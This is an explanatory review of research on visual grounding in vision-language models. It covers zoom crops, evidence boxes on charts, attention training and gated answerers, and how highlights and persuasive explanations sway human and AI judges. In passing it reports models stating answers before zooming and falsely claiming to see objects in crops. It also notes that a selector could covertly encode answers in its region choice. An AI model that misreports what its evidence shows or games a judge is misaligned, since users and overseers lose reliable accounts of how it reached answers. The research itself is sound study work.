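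DeepEyes often produces its answer before it zooms in. When asked about the colour of a cart, it wrote that the cart was green and chose the matching option before requesting a crop. Its first piece of text stated or implied an answer to 88.0% of the questions, and its final answer was the same in 95.2% of those cases. Pixel Reasoner and CodeV answered this early on only 21.8% and 8.2% of questions, so their false claims need another explanation.

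### Training on questions where the crop helps

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to choose training questions that the current model answers better when it receives the correct crop. They keep a question if

accuracy with full image and correct crop − accuracy with full image alone ≥ a minimum gain

Suppose the model answers a question correctly in 3 of 10 attempts with the full image and in 8 of 10 when it also has the crop. Zooming is worthwhile here because it raises accuracy by 50 percentage points. Later in training, the model may get 8 of 10 right from the full image alone, and the question would then fail the test. Repeating the test during training keeps the questions suited to the model's current visual ability.

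The method requires knowing the correct crop in advance. The researchers used image-segmentation software to locate objects no larger than 64 by 64 pixels in large images, and had another model write questions about those objects. During training, 22.6% of the questions they checked passed the test. They also rewarded the model for answering correctly without the tool when it didn't need to zoom, and included some questions whose evidence they had blurred or covered.

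FaithTwI, the resulting model, correctly classified whether the object was in the crop 94.5% of the time. When its first crop missed the object, it detected the miss and zoomed again in 92.4% of cases. On HR-Bench images at 8K resolution, the zoom tool raised its accuracy from 71.5% to 77.3%, a larger gain than any of the three earlier models achieved.

The model learned to describe its crops correctly more from worked examples than from the choice of questions. Before reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 of these examples, some of which include crops that miss their target. After each crop, the example text describes what is there and states whether the object is visible, which is almost exactly what their test measures. A version trained with these examples but without the question selection or the reward for answering directly still reached 91.9% recognition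 accuracy. A version with the selection and the reward but without the examples reached only 51.9%, and claimed to see the object in 96.3% of crops that lacked it.

Removing easy questions didn't prevent the false claims, which weakens the idea that such questions are the main cause. The question selection and the reward together did more to make the crops useful. Without either of them, accuracy on the 8K images fell from 77.3% to 71.9%.

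Two other systems also teach models to deal with bad crops. *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) has the same model judge whether each processed image helps to answer the question, then removes unhelpful images and gives the model the reason they didn't help. *ZoomLynx* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a model's failed crops in its training examples and has a stronger model show how to recover from them. In one test, after a forced first crop that showed only water, the trained model located the bridge it had been asked about and counted six arches.

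### Charts and frontier models

The experiments that replaced crops used mostly photographs, and none has separate results for charts. The chart results that exist come from broader tests of visual tools.

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, tested DeepEyesV2, a successor to DeepEyes that writes code to crop and edit images or perform calculations. Its accuracy on ChartQA was 88.1% with tools and 83.3% without them. On the reasoning questions in CharXiv, it was 45.9% with tools and 46.2% without. Across all the chart questions on which the model used a tool, it answered 68.1% correctly both with and without tools. Tools corrected a wrong answer on 7.4% of these questions and made a correct answer wrong on 6.8%.

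Guo and colleagues then removed parts of the finished responses. On charts, when they kept the code but deleted its result, the new answer matched the original in correctness 90.8% of the time. When they kept the result but deleted the code, this fell to 85.8%. Writing the code seems to have mattered more for this model than receiving its result. But the results included numbers as well as images, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of a crop.

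Writing a request for an image may help because it makes the model state what it is looking for and where. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 65,000 examples. One received the images it requested, and the other received only a note that the image had been skipped. The version without the images did slightly better on charts, scoring 66.2% against 64.5% on ChartQA and 41.9% against 39.8% on CharXiv.

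If the text of the request helps the model rather than the crop, its coordinates might direct the model to the right part of the full chart. The stated box could then be faithful even though the crop added nothing. Shao and colleagues didn't test whether this happens. Their ChartQA result also needs caution because both trained versions had become much worse at ordinary chart questions than the original model, which scored 86.4% when it answered directly.

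Crops should matter more on charts whose details are hard to see in the full image. *OpenVisTool* (2026), which creates training examples for visual tools, recommends cropping charts with several subplots, dense legends or small tick labels. Replacing the crop on such a chart would be a better test of whether it affects the answer than replacing it on a simple bar chart with large printed values.

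Liu, Wang, Zhao and their respective colleagues replaced crops only in open models with at most about 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues note that outside researchers can't replace the images that closed models such as OpenAI's o3 receive while reasoning, and they leave open whether their findings apply to such models. Wei and colleagues compare their 4-billion-parameter models with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and report higher scores on V\*. But the two larger models answered directly, so the comparison doesn't show how they would use a crop.

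## Can a system be built so that its answer depends on the region it shows?

Better rewards and training questions can make a model's crops more useful, but the model can still answer from the full image. Other developers have trained models to base their answers on regions that people or software marked as relevant. A more drastic option is to give the part of the system that answers only the selected region. Training is far more common, but a negative result from 2020 shows that its benefits are easy to misread.

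### Training on the wrong regions worked just as well

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) studied older models that answer questions about photographs by scoring every possible answer. Such models often learn which answers are common for each type of question and make little use of the image. The VQA-CPv2 dataset reveals this by changing how common each answer is between training and testing. For example, "tennis" may be the usual answer to questions about sports in training but a rare one in the test.

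Two training methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this test, apparently by making models rely on the right regions of an image. HINT ranks the regions of a photograph twice, by how important people consider them and by how sensitive the model's answer is to them, and penalizes differences between the rankings. SCR penalizes a model if the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one.

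Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version they reversed the human importance scores, so that the least relevant regions counted most. In others they used random scores, which either stayed fixed or changed with every pass through the training data.

| Regions used in training | Test accuracy, HINT | Test accuracy, SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
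| Marked by people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the trained versions were not statistically significant. Versions trained on human-marked regions and versions trained on the wrong regions were also both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. HINT lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0% to 73.9%. The model had partly lost the answer patterns it learned from those questions, which helped on a test where the patterns were misleading. On VQAv2, where the patterns are the same in training and test, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

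If this explanation is right, a method that uses no regions at all should work too. The researchers tried one:

loss = error against the correct answer + error against a score of zero for every answer

The second term penalizes the model for giving any answer a high score, even the correct one. Applying it to 1% of the training examples raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

The human-marked regions did have some effect on which regions the models relied on. A correct answer counted as properly grounded if the region with the most influence on it was among the three most relevant. This happened more often than in the other versions, but for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

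*On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) reviews the research that followed. Some of it found that well-grounded answers are more likely to be correct, and that this relationship depends heavily on how grounding is measured. Reich and Schultz argue that a proper answer needs both the relevant part of the image and correct reasoning about it. A model's grounding can therefore improve without making it more accurate, because its reasoning may still fail, and it can also become more accurate without better grounding.

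Reich and Schultz also checked whether tests with shifted answer patterns require grounding. On four such tests, they measured whether two older models relied on the relevant regions. Depending on the model and test, 64% to 78% of the correct answers were badly grounded. Since a model can do well on these tests without using the right part of the image, they propose building tests that require a model to use it.

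### Redrawing the chart with its boxes

Work on charts has mostly trained models to produce boxes while they reason. In *ChartPoint* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a reasoning step and a box, software draws the box on the chart, and the model receives the redrawn chart before it continues. For a question about a population in 2012, the training example has boxes around the year on the horizontal axis, the point on the line and the matching part of the vertical axis. These boxes closely match the steps Gillan and colleagues listed for human readers.

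Xu and colleagues made the training boxes from plotting code. A language model wrote a question and its reasoning steps, then edited the code to place an "@" at the spot each step refers to. Software redrew the chart and searched it for the symbol. Experts reviewed 100 examples and approved the boxes in 91.

On ChartBench, a set of charts without printed values, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 61.7% before this training. It reached 63.0% after training on general chart data and written reasoning steps, and 66.0% when the reasoning data also included boxes. The three extra points are the best estimate of what the boxes contributed, but the data with boxes also included separate exercises in locating chart elements, which could have made the model better at reading charts even if it ignored the boxes drawn on them.

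Some indirect evidence suggests that the quality of the boxes matters. The same training raised ChartBench accuracy by 4.0 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 3.2 for Qwen2-VL, which are both good at locating objects. It changed the scores of Qwen-VL and ChartMoE, which are poor at locating objects, by less than 0.3 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that the method depends on a model's ability to locate things. That seems plausible, but the four models differ in many other ways, and the weaker ones may have been worse at learning from the new data.

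### Better answers without the boxes

*CURV* trains models on chart questions in two stages. In the first, the model learns to draw a box for each reasoning step. In the second, software uses each box to mark the chart, and the model receives the marked chart before its next step. The mark can be a transparent yellow highlight, a red outline or an enlarged crop, and the yellow highlight generally worked best.

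After only the first stage, which trained the model on boxes alone, it did better on simple questions but worse on harder ones, so learning to locate the evidence did not by itself teach it to combine several pieces. After both stages, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 72.5% to 75.0% on ChartQA and from 32.5% to 36.7% on CharXiv.

According to the paper's appendix, the trained models do best when they answer directly, without writing any boxes. The table compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B before and after training, using the yellow highlight. The results with boxes come from a random sample of 500 questions, so the comparison with direct answers is only approximate.

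| Questions | Direct answer, before | Direct answer, after | With boxes, before | With boxes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation, one chart | 54.2% | 69.9% | 45.0% | 52.0% |
| Several operations, one chart | 28.7% | 40.2% | 21.5% | 23.0% |
| Several charts | 19.0% | 26.1% | 17.5% | 19.5% |

Training also improved the boxes. On the simplest questions, their average IoU with the reference boxes rose from 48% to 58%. But users who want boxes to check have to accept less accurate answers than they would get without them.

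*CURV* attributes the loss to accumulating errors, since an inaccurate box early on can mislead every later step. During training, the marked charts always showed the correct regions, but in use they show the regions the model chooses, so the model had little chance to learn how to recover from a bad one. If this explanation is right, the answers depend on the boxes to some extent. But writing a long structured response could also lower accuracy for other reasons, such as the model losing track of the question.

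### Boxes written as part of a check

*Chart-FR1* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the model pause during its reasoning to write down text it has read from the chart, along with boxes around the relevant regions. The model then checks its earlier reasoning against them. In one training example, the model first gives a bar's value as 1,320. During the check, it quotes the label "1290", boxes the bar, and corrects its answer.

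GPT-5 created these examples by inserting checks into reasoning that another model had already written. It was given the correct answer and instructed to avoid implying that it already knew it. The examples therefore don't record how a model found its own mistake. A model trained on them learns to write something that looks like a check, but it may or may not look at the chart again when it does so.

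The reinforcement learning that follows does little to settle this, because no part of the reward depends on whether a box is in the right place or whether the answer used it. The training rewards correct answers, with small bonuses for using the required format and for avoiding overlapping boxes and repeated text.

The full method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on five chart benchmarks from 61.0% to 67.1%. Accuracy was 65.2% without the boxes, and 64.5% with the boxes but without the quoted text. The boxes therefore account for about 2 of the 6 points. On EvoChart, one of the five benchmarks, the version without boxes scored slightly higher than the full method, 59.7% against 59.2%.

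### The missing control

The ablation experiments for ChartPoint, CURV and Chart-FR1 remove the boxes, change their format or vary the training. None replaces the boxes with wrong or random ones, the control that overturned the earlier explanation of HINT and SCR. *CURV* reports that GPT-4o and an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered better when they received the correct regions. That shows accurate regions can help, but without a comparison using wrong regions, part of the benefit could come from the extra steps or images.

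To find out what the training contributed, one could train a second model on the same examples with the boxes shuffled between charts. If the second model improved as much as the first, the location of the boxes would not explain the gain.

One could test whether a finished model uses its boxes by moving a box while the model is reasoning. Suppose the model boxes a bar with a value of 38, and the experimenters move the box to the neighbouring bar, which has a value of 61. If the model then reads 61, the box directs its reading. If it still reads 38, it may have ignored the box or recognized that the box was wrong. Recognizing the mistake would be good behaviour, but the box still would not have determined what the model read.

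### Training attention towards the evidence

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) trains a model's attention directly, so the model doesn't need to write coordinates. Gemini 3 Flash was given each question and its correct answer, then drew boxes around the relevant evidence in the training images. The model begins its response with a special marker token, and training pushes about 80% of that token's attention onto the boxed regions.

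The next stage tries to reward the use of that evidence. Software masks the boxed regions and measures how much the prediction for each token of the model's response changes. It treats the tokens whose predictions change most as dependent on the image, and calculates

attention ratio = average attention to the image from image-dependent tokens / average attention to the image from the other tokens

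A correct answer earns an extra reward if this ratio is above 2. The method masks the boxed regions to decide which tokens depend on the evidence, which is better than assuming it from attention alone. But it applies no matching mask elsewhere, so some predictions may change because of the mask itself. The reward also counts attention to any part of the image, so a model could earn it by attending to the wrong bar when it generates the evidence-dependent tokens.

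The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on seven benchmarks, five of which test mathematical reasoning with images.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Reinforcement learning for correct answers | 47.9 |
| The same, after fine-tuning on examples without attention training | 48.6 |
| The same, after fine-tuning with attention training | 49.2 |
| The same, with the extra reward for using evidence | 51.3 |

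Training attention towards the boxes added only 0.6 points, and the main experiments don't include a control trained towards random boxes. Given the 2020 results, a gain this small can't be credited to better grounding without that control. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, tripling the weight given to attention training made the model less consistent across versions of the same problem than it was with no attention training.

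The extra reward added more, and *Faithful-MR1* offers some evidence about why. Gemini 3 Flash examined 788 responses to geometry and other maths problems whose details appeared only in the image. It recorded which visual facts each response stated correctly and which of those the response then used consistently in its reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B consistently used 63.3% of the facts it stated correctly, and the trained model used 66.7%.

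That improvement is small next to the rise in correct answers on the same problems, from 26.5% to 45.1%. Another training method, VPPO, raised accuracy to 41.9% while the share of facts used stayed at about 63%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from something other than greater use of the facts. The measure is also based only on what the response says, so it can be used to detect contradictions in the written reasoning but not to determine what the model computed.

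### Boxes before a diagnosis

A developer can also fix the order of the response so that the box always comes before the answer. Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *S-Chain*, did this for brain scans of people with and without dementia. Three doctors boxed the abnormal regions on about 12,000 images, described them, graded their severity and agreed on the annotations. The researchers then trained VLMs to write all of this in order:

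boxes → description → severity grade → diagnosis

Each part can draw on the parts before it, so the model can use the boxes as well as the whole scan when it writes the diagnosis. But it is trained only to predict the doctors' next word. If the scan alone is enough to predict the diagnosis, training doesn't particularly encourage the model to use the boxes. The model also continues from the doctors' boxes during training, but has to continue from its own in use.

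Le-Duc and colleagues got better results from training on the doctors' annotations than from training on reasoning generated by GPT-4.1. This comparison is closer to a control with faulty boxes than anything in the chart studies, but the descriptions and grades differed too, and the test images came from only nine patients. When the researchers examined whether the reasoning followed the boxes, they found important discrepancies between the written steps and the visual evidence those steps referred to. Putting the box first had not been enough to connect the two, so they developed another training method to do that.

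### Hiding everything outside the region

All of these systems leave the full image in view. CoExVQA, a system for questions about documents, restricts the view instead. It predicts a map of where the evidence is, and this map acts as a gate that controls what the later stages can see. In simplified form, a gated system works like this:

region = selector(whole image, question)

answer = answerer(image inside the region, question)

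If the gate works, everything the answerer gets from the image comes through the region. For example, if the gate passes only the "38" printed above a bar, the answerer can't have read the bar's height. Masking can't easily show whether a model read the label or the bar.

The answerer can still ignore the region and guess from the question or from general knowledge. A simple check is to give it a blank region and see whether it still answers 38, which would show that it didn't need the original region.

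A gate also doesn't show why the selector chose the region. Suppose the question is which of twelve products sold the most, and the selector passes only the tallest bar and its name. The selector has already compared the twelve bars, so the answerer only reads out the name. The highlight is faithful to the answerer's step but leaves out the comparison, where a mistake is most likely.

Information can leak around a gate in several ways.

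- **Through the encoder.** Visual tokens contain information from outside their own part of the image, so a gate that hides tokens after the encoder has mixed them will leak. Cutting out the region first and encoding it separately avoids this.
- **Through partial hiding.** A gate that only weakens the tokens outside the region may leave enough of a signal for later layers to use.
- **Through earlier text.** DeepEyes usually states or implies an answer before it zooms in. If a gated answerer could read text like that, it wouldn't need the region.
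- **Through the choice of region.** A selector could work out the answer to a yes/no question and pass the left side of the chart for "yes" and the right side for "no". If developers train both parts together and reward only correct answers, nothing discourages such a code.

Experimenters can test for these leaks by holding the region fixed and changing the chart. If a change outside the region changes the answer, information is bypassing the gate. If changing the value inside the region leaves the answer the same, the answerer isn't reading the region and may be getting the answer from the region's location.

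Gating is also likely to lower accuracy, because the answerer can't see evidence that the selector leaves out. Suppose the answerer is right on 90% of questions when it has the evidence, and the selector passes all the necessary evidence for 90% of questions. If the answerer fails on the rest, the system will be right 81% of the time. Charts make selection harder because the evidence is often in several places. A developer can reduce the loss by passing larger regions, but a gate that passes the whole chart doesn't narrow down what the answer depends on. A gated system's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the size of its regions is also reported.

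### Showing the values instead of the region

A system can also output the information it extracted from a figure instead of highlighting regions. Chart-RVR, for example, outputs the chart type, a reconstructed table of the data and the computation that leads to the answer.

A table of the values a model read can reveal errors that a box around a region does not. Suppose a model reads a bar at 38 as 35 and subtracts 20 to get 15. A box around the bar would be in the right place despite the misreading. A table that lists 35 shows the mistake to anyone who compares it with the chart, and the written subtraction shows that the arithmetic was correct. Stating the chart type can be just as revealing. In a stacked bar chart, a segment that runs from 20 to 38 has a value of 18, but a model that mistakes the chart for an ordinary bar chart may report 38.

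The results for *Chart-FR1* suggest that quoting text from a chart can help a model at least as much as boxing regions of it. Leaving out the quoted text lowered average accuracy by 2.6 points, compared with 1.9 for leaving out the boxes. The text included legend entries and axis labels as well as values, so this isn't a direct test of data tables.

Checking a table takes more work than checking a box. A chart with five lines and twenty years has a hundred values, and the reader has to find the mark for each one that matters. A table also doesn't show where its values came from, and a model could fill in the table for a well-known published chart from memory. Adding a box for each value used in the computation would ease both problems.

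A correct table doesn't show that the model used it to compute the answer. *Faithful-MR1* describes a geometry problem in which another model, Vision-SR1, correctly stated that an angle was 55° but then used 125° for it in the derivation. Across the 788 responses, about half of the facts Vision-SR1 stated correctly went unused or were used with inconsistent values. A reader can catch a contradiction like this, but can't tell whether the model reached its answer first and then wrote a table and a computation to fit it.

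One can test whether the answer depends on the table by changing a value, for example from 38 to 61, and letting the model continue. If the answer changes to match, the model is using the table. The scatter-plot experiments by Tartaglini and colleagues give some reason to expect the answer to change for calculations, but not for questions about overall patterns.

A developer can ensure that the answer depends on the table by having ordinary software compute it from the table, which also avoids arithmetic errors. The model still has to produce the table and choose the right calculation, and it could adjust either of them to reach an answer it already had.

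## Do highlighted regions help people and AI judges catch wrong answers?

A useful highlight makes readers more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. In several experiments, highlights or explanations made people and AI judges more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

A single accuracy figure can hide an increase in the number of wrong answers a reader accepts. Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Without highlights, a reader accepts 64 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones, so 76 of the 100 decisions are correct. With highlights, the reader accepts 76 right answers and 14 wrong ones. Correct decisions rise to 82, even though the reader accepts almost twice as many wrong answers. Experiments therefore need to report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

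### Errors a box exposes and errors it hides

Suppose a bar chart shows product B at 38 in 2021 and 52 in 2022, and someone asks for the 2021 value. If the model answers 52 and boxes the 2022 bar, the reader only has to check the year under the box to find the mistake.

If a model boxes the 2021 bar in a chart but misreads its height as 35, the box makes the error look supported. The same happens if the model repeats 35 from an older report without reading the bar. To catch either error, the reader has to check the bar against the axis, and a well-placed box may make that seem unnecessary. A box can also draw attention away from the rest of the figure. If a model boxes the second-tallest of twelve bars and calls it the highest, the reader has to look outside the box to find the taller one.

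Radiologists described a similar division in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, about an AI system that classifies how far a cancer has spread. With one type of explanation, they could catch local errors by checking individual lesions but couldn't evaluate the logic of the classification. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes cases in which a radiology model attended to the right region of a chest X-ray but still answered incorrectly. In Lu and colleagues' tests on scientific figures, reading errors were the more common kind.

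People can often agree on whether a box covers the right evidence. In *DIAGRAMS* (2026), annotators reviewing proposed evidence boxes for ChartQA questions agreed with each other on 83% of items by one criterion and 87% by another. But these annotators were asked to review the boxes, and ordinary users may not check at all. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), which studied novices making charts with ChatGPT, recorded only three attempts to verify the data.

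### How explanations affect AI judges

Developers also use VLMs as judges of other models' answers during training and evaluation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations affect 14 of these judges. They used 180 questions about medical images, charts, and images that tend to provoke false descriptions. GPT-5.4 mini answered each question once, getting 84 right and 96 wrong.

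The judges received the image, the question and the answer, but no reference answer. They rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and the researchers counted the upper two ratings as acceptance. The image and the answer stayed the same while the explanation varied:

- a plain justification written after the answer
- the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini wrote along with the answer
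- a persuasive version of that reasoning, using one of 41 techniques such as flattery or threats
- generic text that would fit any image
- the reasoning for a different question from the same field

The study reports how often judges rejected wrong and right answers. The table converts these rejection rates to acceptance rates, averaged over the 14 judges.

| Explanation | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
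|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| Reasoning written with the answer | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| Persuasive version | 70.1% | 87.4% |
| Generic text | 54.5% | 74.9% |
| Reasoning for another question | 25.5% | 46.0% |

Ordinary justifications raised acceptance of wrong answers about as much as deliberate persuasion did. Generic text slightly lowered it, so the effect seems to come from text that supports the particular answer. When a plausible explanation was added, some judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one, compared with 10% when generic text was added.

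To find out whether explanations made the judges less able to tell right answers from wrong ones or just more lenient, Cai and colleagues calculated two quantities:

discrimination = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

strictness = half the sum of the same two z values

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A judge that rejects 84% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones has a discrimination of 2 and a strictness of 0. If explanations lead it to reject only 69% of wrong answers and 7% of right ones, it accepts 31% of wrong answers instead of 16%, but its discrimination is still about 2 because only its strictness has changed, falling to −0.5.

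The 14 judges changed in much the same way. Plausible explanations lowered their average strictness by 0.39 to 0.45, while the change in discrimination was too small to distinguish from zero. Average accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, even though the judges accepted about 13 more of every 100 wrong answers.

The effect of explanations varied widely between judges. The eight open models accepted about 20 percentage points more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Four of the six commercial models accepted 4 to 13 points more, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted fewer. On charts alone, a plain justification raised average acceptance of wrong answers from 56.2% to 64.4% and of right answers from 75.0% to 87.0%. The percentages imply that this comparison used only 19 wrong chart answers and 27 right ones.

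Being able to answer a question only partly protected judges from persuasive explanations. The researchers had GPT-5.4 mini invent wrong answers to 70 easier questions. The judges' own answers to these questions were right 93% of the time, but persuasive explanations still raised their acceptance of the wrong answers from 16% to about 23%. Warnings helped some judges more than others. In a test of warnings with ten judges, persuasive explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers from 59.8% to 75.6%. Telling the judges to be conservative lowered it to 69.6%, and telling them to work out their own answer first lowered it to 72.5%.

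Cai and colleagues ran the commercial judges with the least reasoning their settings allowed, so those judges might do better with more. In a separate test, six open models wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers.

### A red box around the wrong object

Cai and colleagues also tested boxes, using 120 questions about objects in everyday photographs. They paired each question once with its correct answer and once with another object in the same photograph, giving 240 answers to judge. In one condition, judges saw a plain justification. In another, they also saw a red box around the object the answer named, and the prompt described the box as candidate visual evidence.

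The first three columns of numbers show the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, and the last three show the share of right answers they accepted.

| Judge | Wrong, no explanation | Wrong, text | Wrong, text and box | Right, no explanation | Right, text | Right, text and box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.5% | 9.2% | 8.3% | 90.8% | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 18.3% | 16.7% | 85.8% | 92.5% | 93.3% |
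| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 29.2% | 28.3% | 85.8% | 92.5% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 35.0% | 48.3% | 55.8% | 90.0% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 18.3% | 34.2% | 36.7% | 92.5% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 35.0% | 40.8% | 58.3% | 85.0% | 91.7% | 97.5% |
| Average of 12 judges | 27.0% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 86.3% | 96.0% | 96.4% |

On average, judges accepted wrong answers 7.2 points more often when the box was added to the text, and right answers only 0.4 points more often. They already accepted 96% of right answers, so that rate had little room to rise. With the text and the box together, they accepted almost half of the wrong answers, compared with about a quarter when they saw no explanation.

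Nine of the 12 judges accepted more wrong answers with the box than with the text alone, although a box should help expose these errors. Suppose the question is what stands on the table, and the answer is a lamp that stands on the floor. A box around the lamp shows that it is on the floor, just as a box around a bar can show that it is for the wrong year. These nine judges may have confirmed that the box contained a lamp without checking whether the lamp answered the question.

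The three strongest commercial judges accepted slightly fewer wrong answers with the box than with the text alone, so the box doesn't always do harm. The experiment didn't test a box without text or a box in an unrelated place, so it can't separate the effect of the box's position from the effect of a prompt that calls the box evidence.

### Boxes and heatmaps for doctors

In a 2022 online experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. The advice was correct for six X-rays and incorrect for two, chosen at random. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions said to support the advice, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition.

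When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes gave the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw a typical example. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Physicians spent less time on advice that came with boxes, about 19 seconds instead of 23, and aligned their diagnoses with it more quickly whether it was right or wrong. Radiologists had drawn the boxes to imitate an AI tool, so the boxes reflected no computation and influenced the physicians through their plausibility alone. The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether boxes are better or worse than no explanation.

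Heatmaps did better in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. All of them saw an AI system's estimate of the probability of a lesion, and one group also saw a heatmap that explained it. In the published version, balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on X-rays with lesions and accuracy on those without) was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without.

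Radiologists detected 90.4% of the lesions both with and without heatmaps. This implies that the gain came from X-rays without lesions, which they correctly cleared about 77% of the time with heatmaps and 68% without. Heatmaps may have helped because a radiologist can dismiss a false alarm when the heatmap is centred on something harmless. When the AI system misses a lesion, there is nothing to highlight, so a heatmap can't expose the error in this way.

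Explanations have had mixed effects on clinicians' performance. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. The review also cites two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust, as useful explanations should. It covers many kinds of explanation besides boxes and heatmaps.

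Over-reliance is also hard to measure. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), clinicians were less accurate on the X-rays that the AI system got wrong even when they saw no AI prediction. Those X-rays were probably harder, so mistakes on them don't all come from trusting the AI system. (The experiment with 220 physicians avoided this problem by varying whether the advice was right for the same X-rays.)

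The reference labels can be wrong too. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) found over-reliance in 15.6% of decisions when it checked them against the original labels for 50 images, and in 7.8% when it used independent labels for the 27 unambiguous ones. Removing the ambiguous images may explain part of this drop. In all the remaining cases of over-reliance, people had agreed with an AI system that missed a real abnormality.

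### No direct test with people reading charts

No published experiment appears to have shown people an AI answer with a box or heatmap on a chart and measured how often they accepted right and wrong answers. The closest is a small study in *ChartCitor* (Goswami, Rossi et al., 2025), which describes a system that boxes the chart elements supporting an answer. Five people reviewed 250 questions and answers with their charts. They rated the system's boxes completely accurate 41% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-4o's. One participant estimated that the boxes could cut the time needed to check ten documents from five hours to 20 minutes.

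Goswami and colleagues present greater user trust as a benefit of the system. But they asked people to rate the boxes and didn't measure how often people caught wrong answers. If the boxes raised trust equally in right and wrong answers, people would catch fewer errors.

A study of highlighted text suggests that faster checking can have this drawback. In *HoT* (2025), people checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with or without highlights on the supporting facts. With highlights, they decided about 15 seconds faster but also tended to be more willing to believe that an answer was right. The paper estimates that highlights still improve overall accuracy on real datasets. This can happen even if people catch fewer errors, as in the example with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

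Whether readers catch wrong answers also depends on their expertise. Nakarmi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodal Reasoning Typology for Grounding Chart-Image Coherence in Science Communication*, asked a neuroscientist and three doctoral students from other fields to judge GPT-5.2's descriptions of 25 pairs of charts and images from brain-injury research. The students found 72% of the descriptions adequate. The neuroscientist found only 52% adequate, mostly because she noticed problems with specialized methods and claims. None of them saw highlighted regions, but a box around the correct panel would probably not help a non-expert notice such problems.

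A direct test on charts would need wrong answers where the model boxed the wrong bar and others where it boxed the right bar but misread the value. Readers would see each answer with no box, with the model's box or with a box on another bar. If the model's box helped readers reject wrong-bar answers but made them accept more misread values, its usefulness would depend on how often the model makes each error.

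People may judge a model's answers better when they're told how good its explanation is than when they see the explanation alone. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) showed people quality scores for a VLM's verbal explanations and asked them to judge whether its answers were right. On questions about photographs, the best score improved their accuracy by 11.1% and reduced over-reliance by 15.4%. The scores worked better than random ones, so the benefit didn't come just from seeing a number.

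A similar score for a box could measure how much the model's answer changes when the boxed region is masked. It would help readers spot an answer that came from memory, but not one based on a misread bar, because that answer would still depend on the bar.
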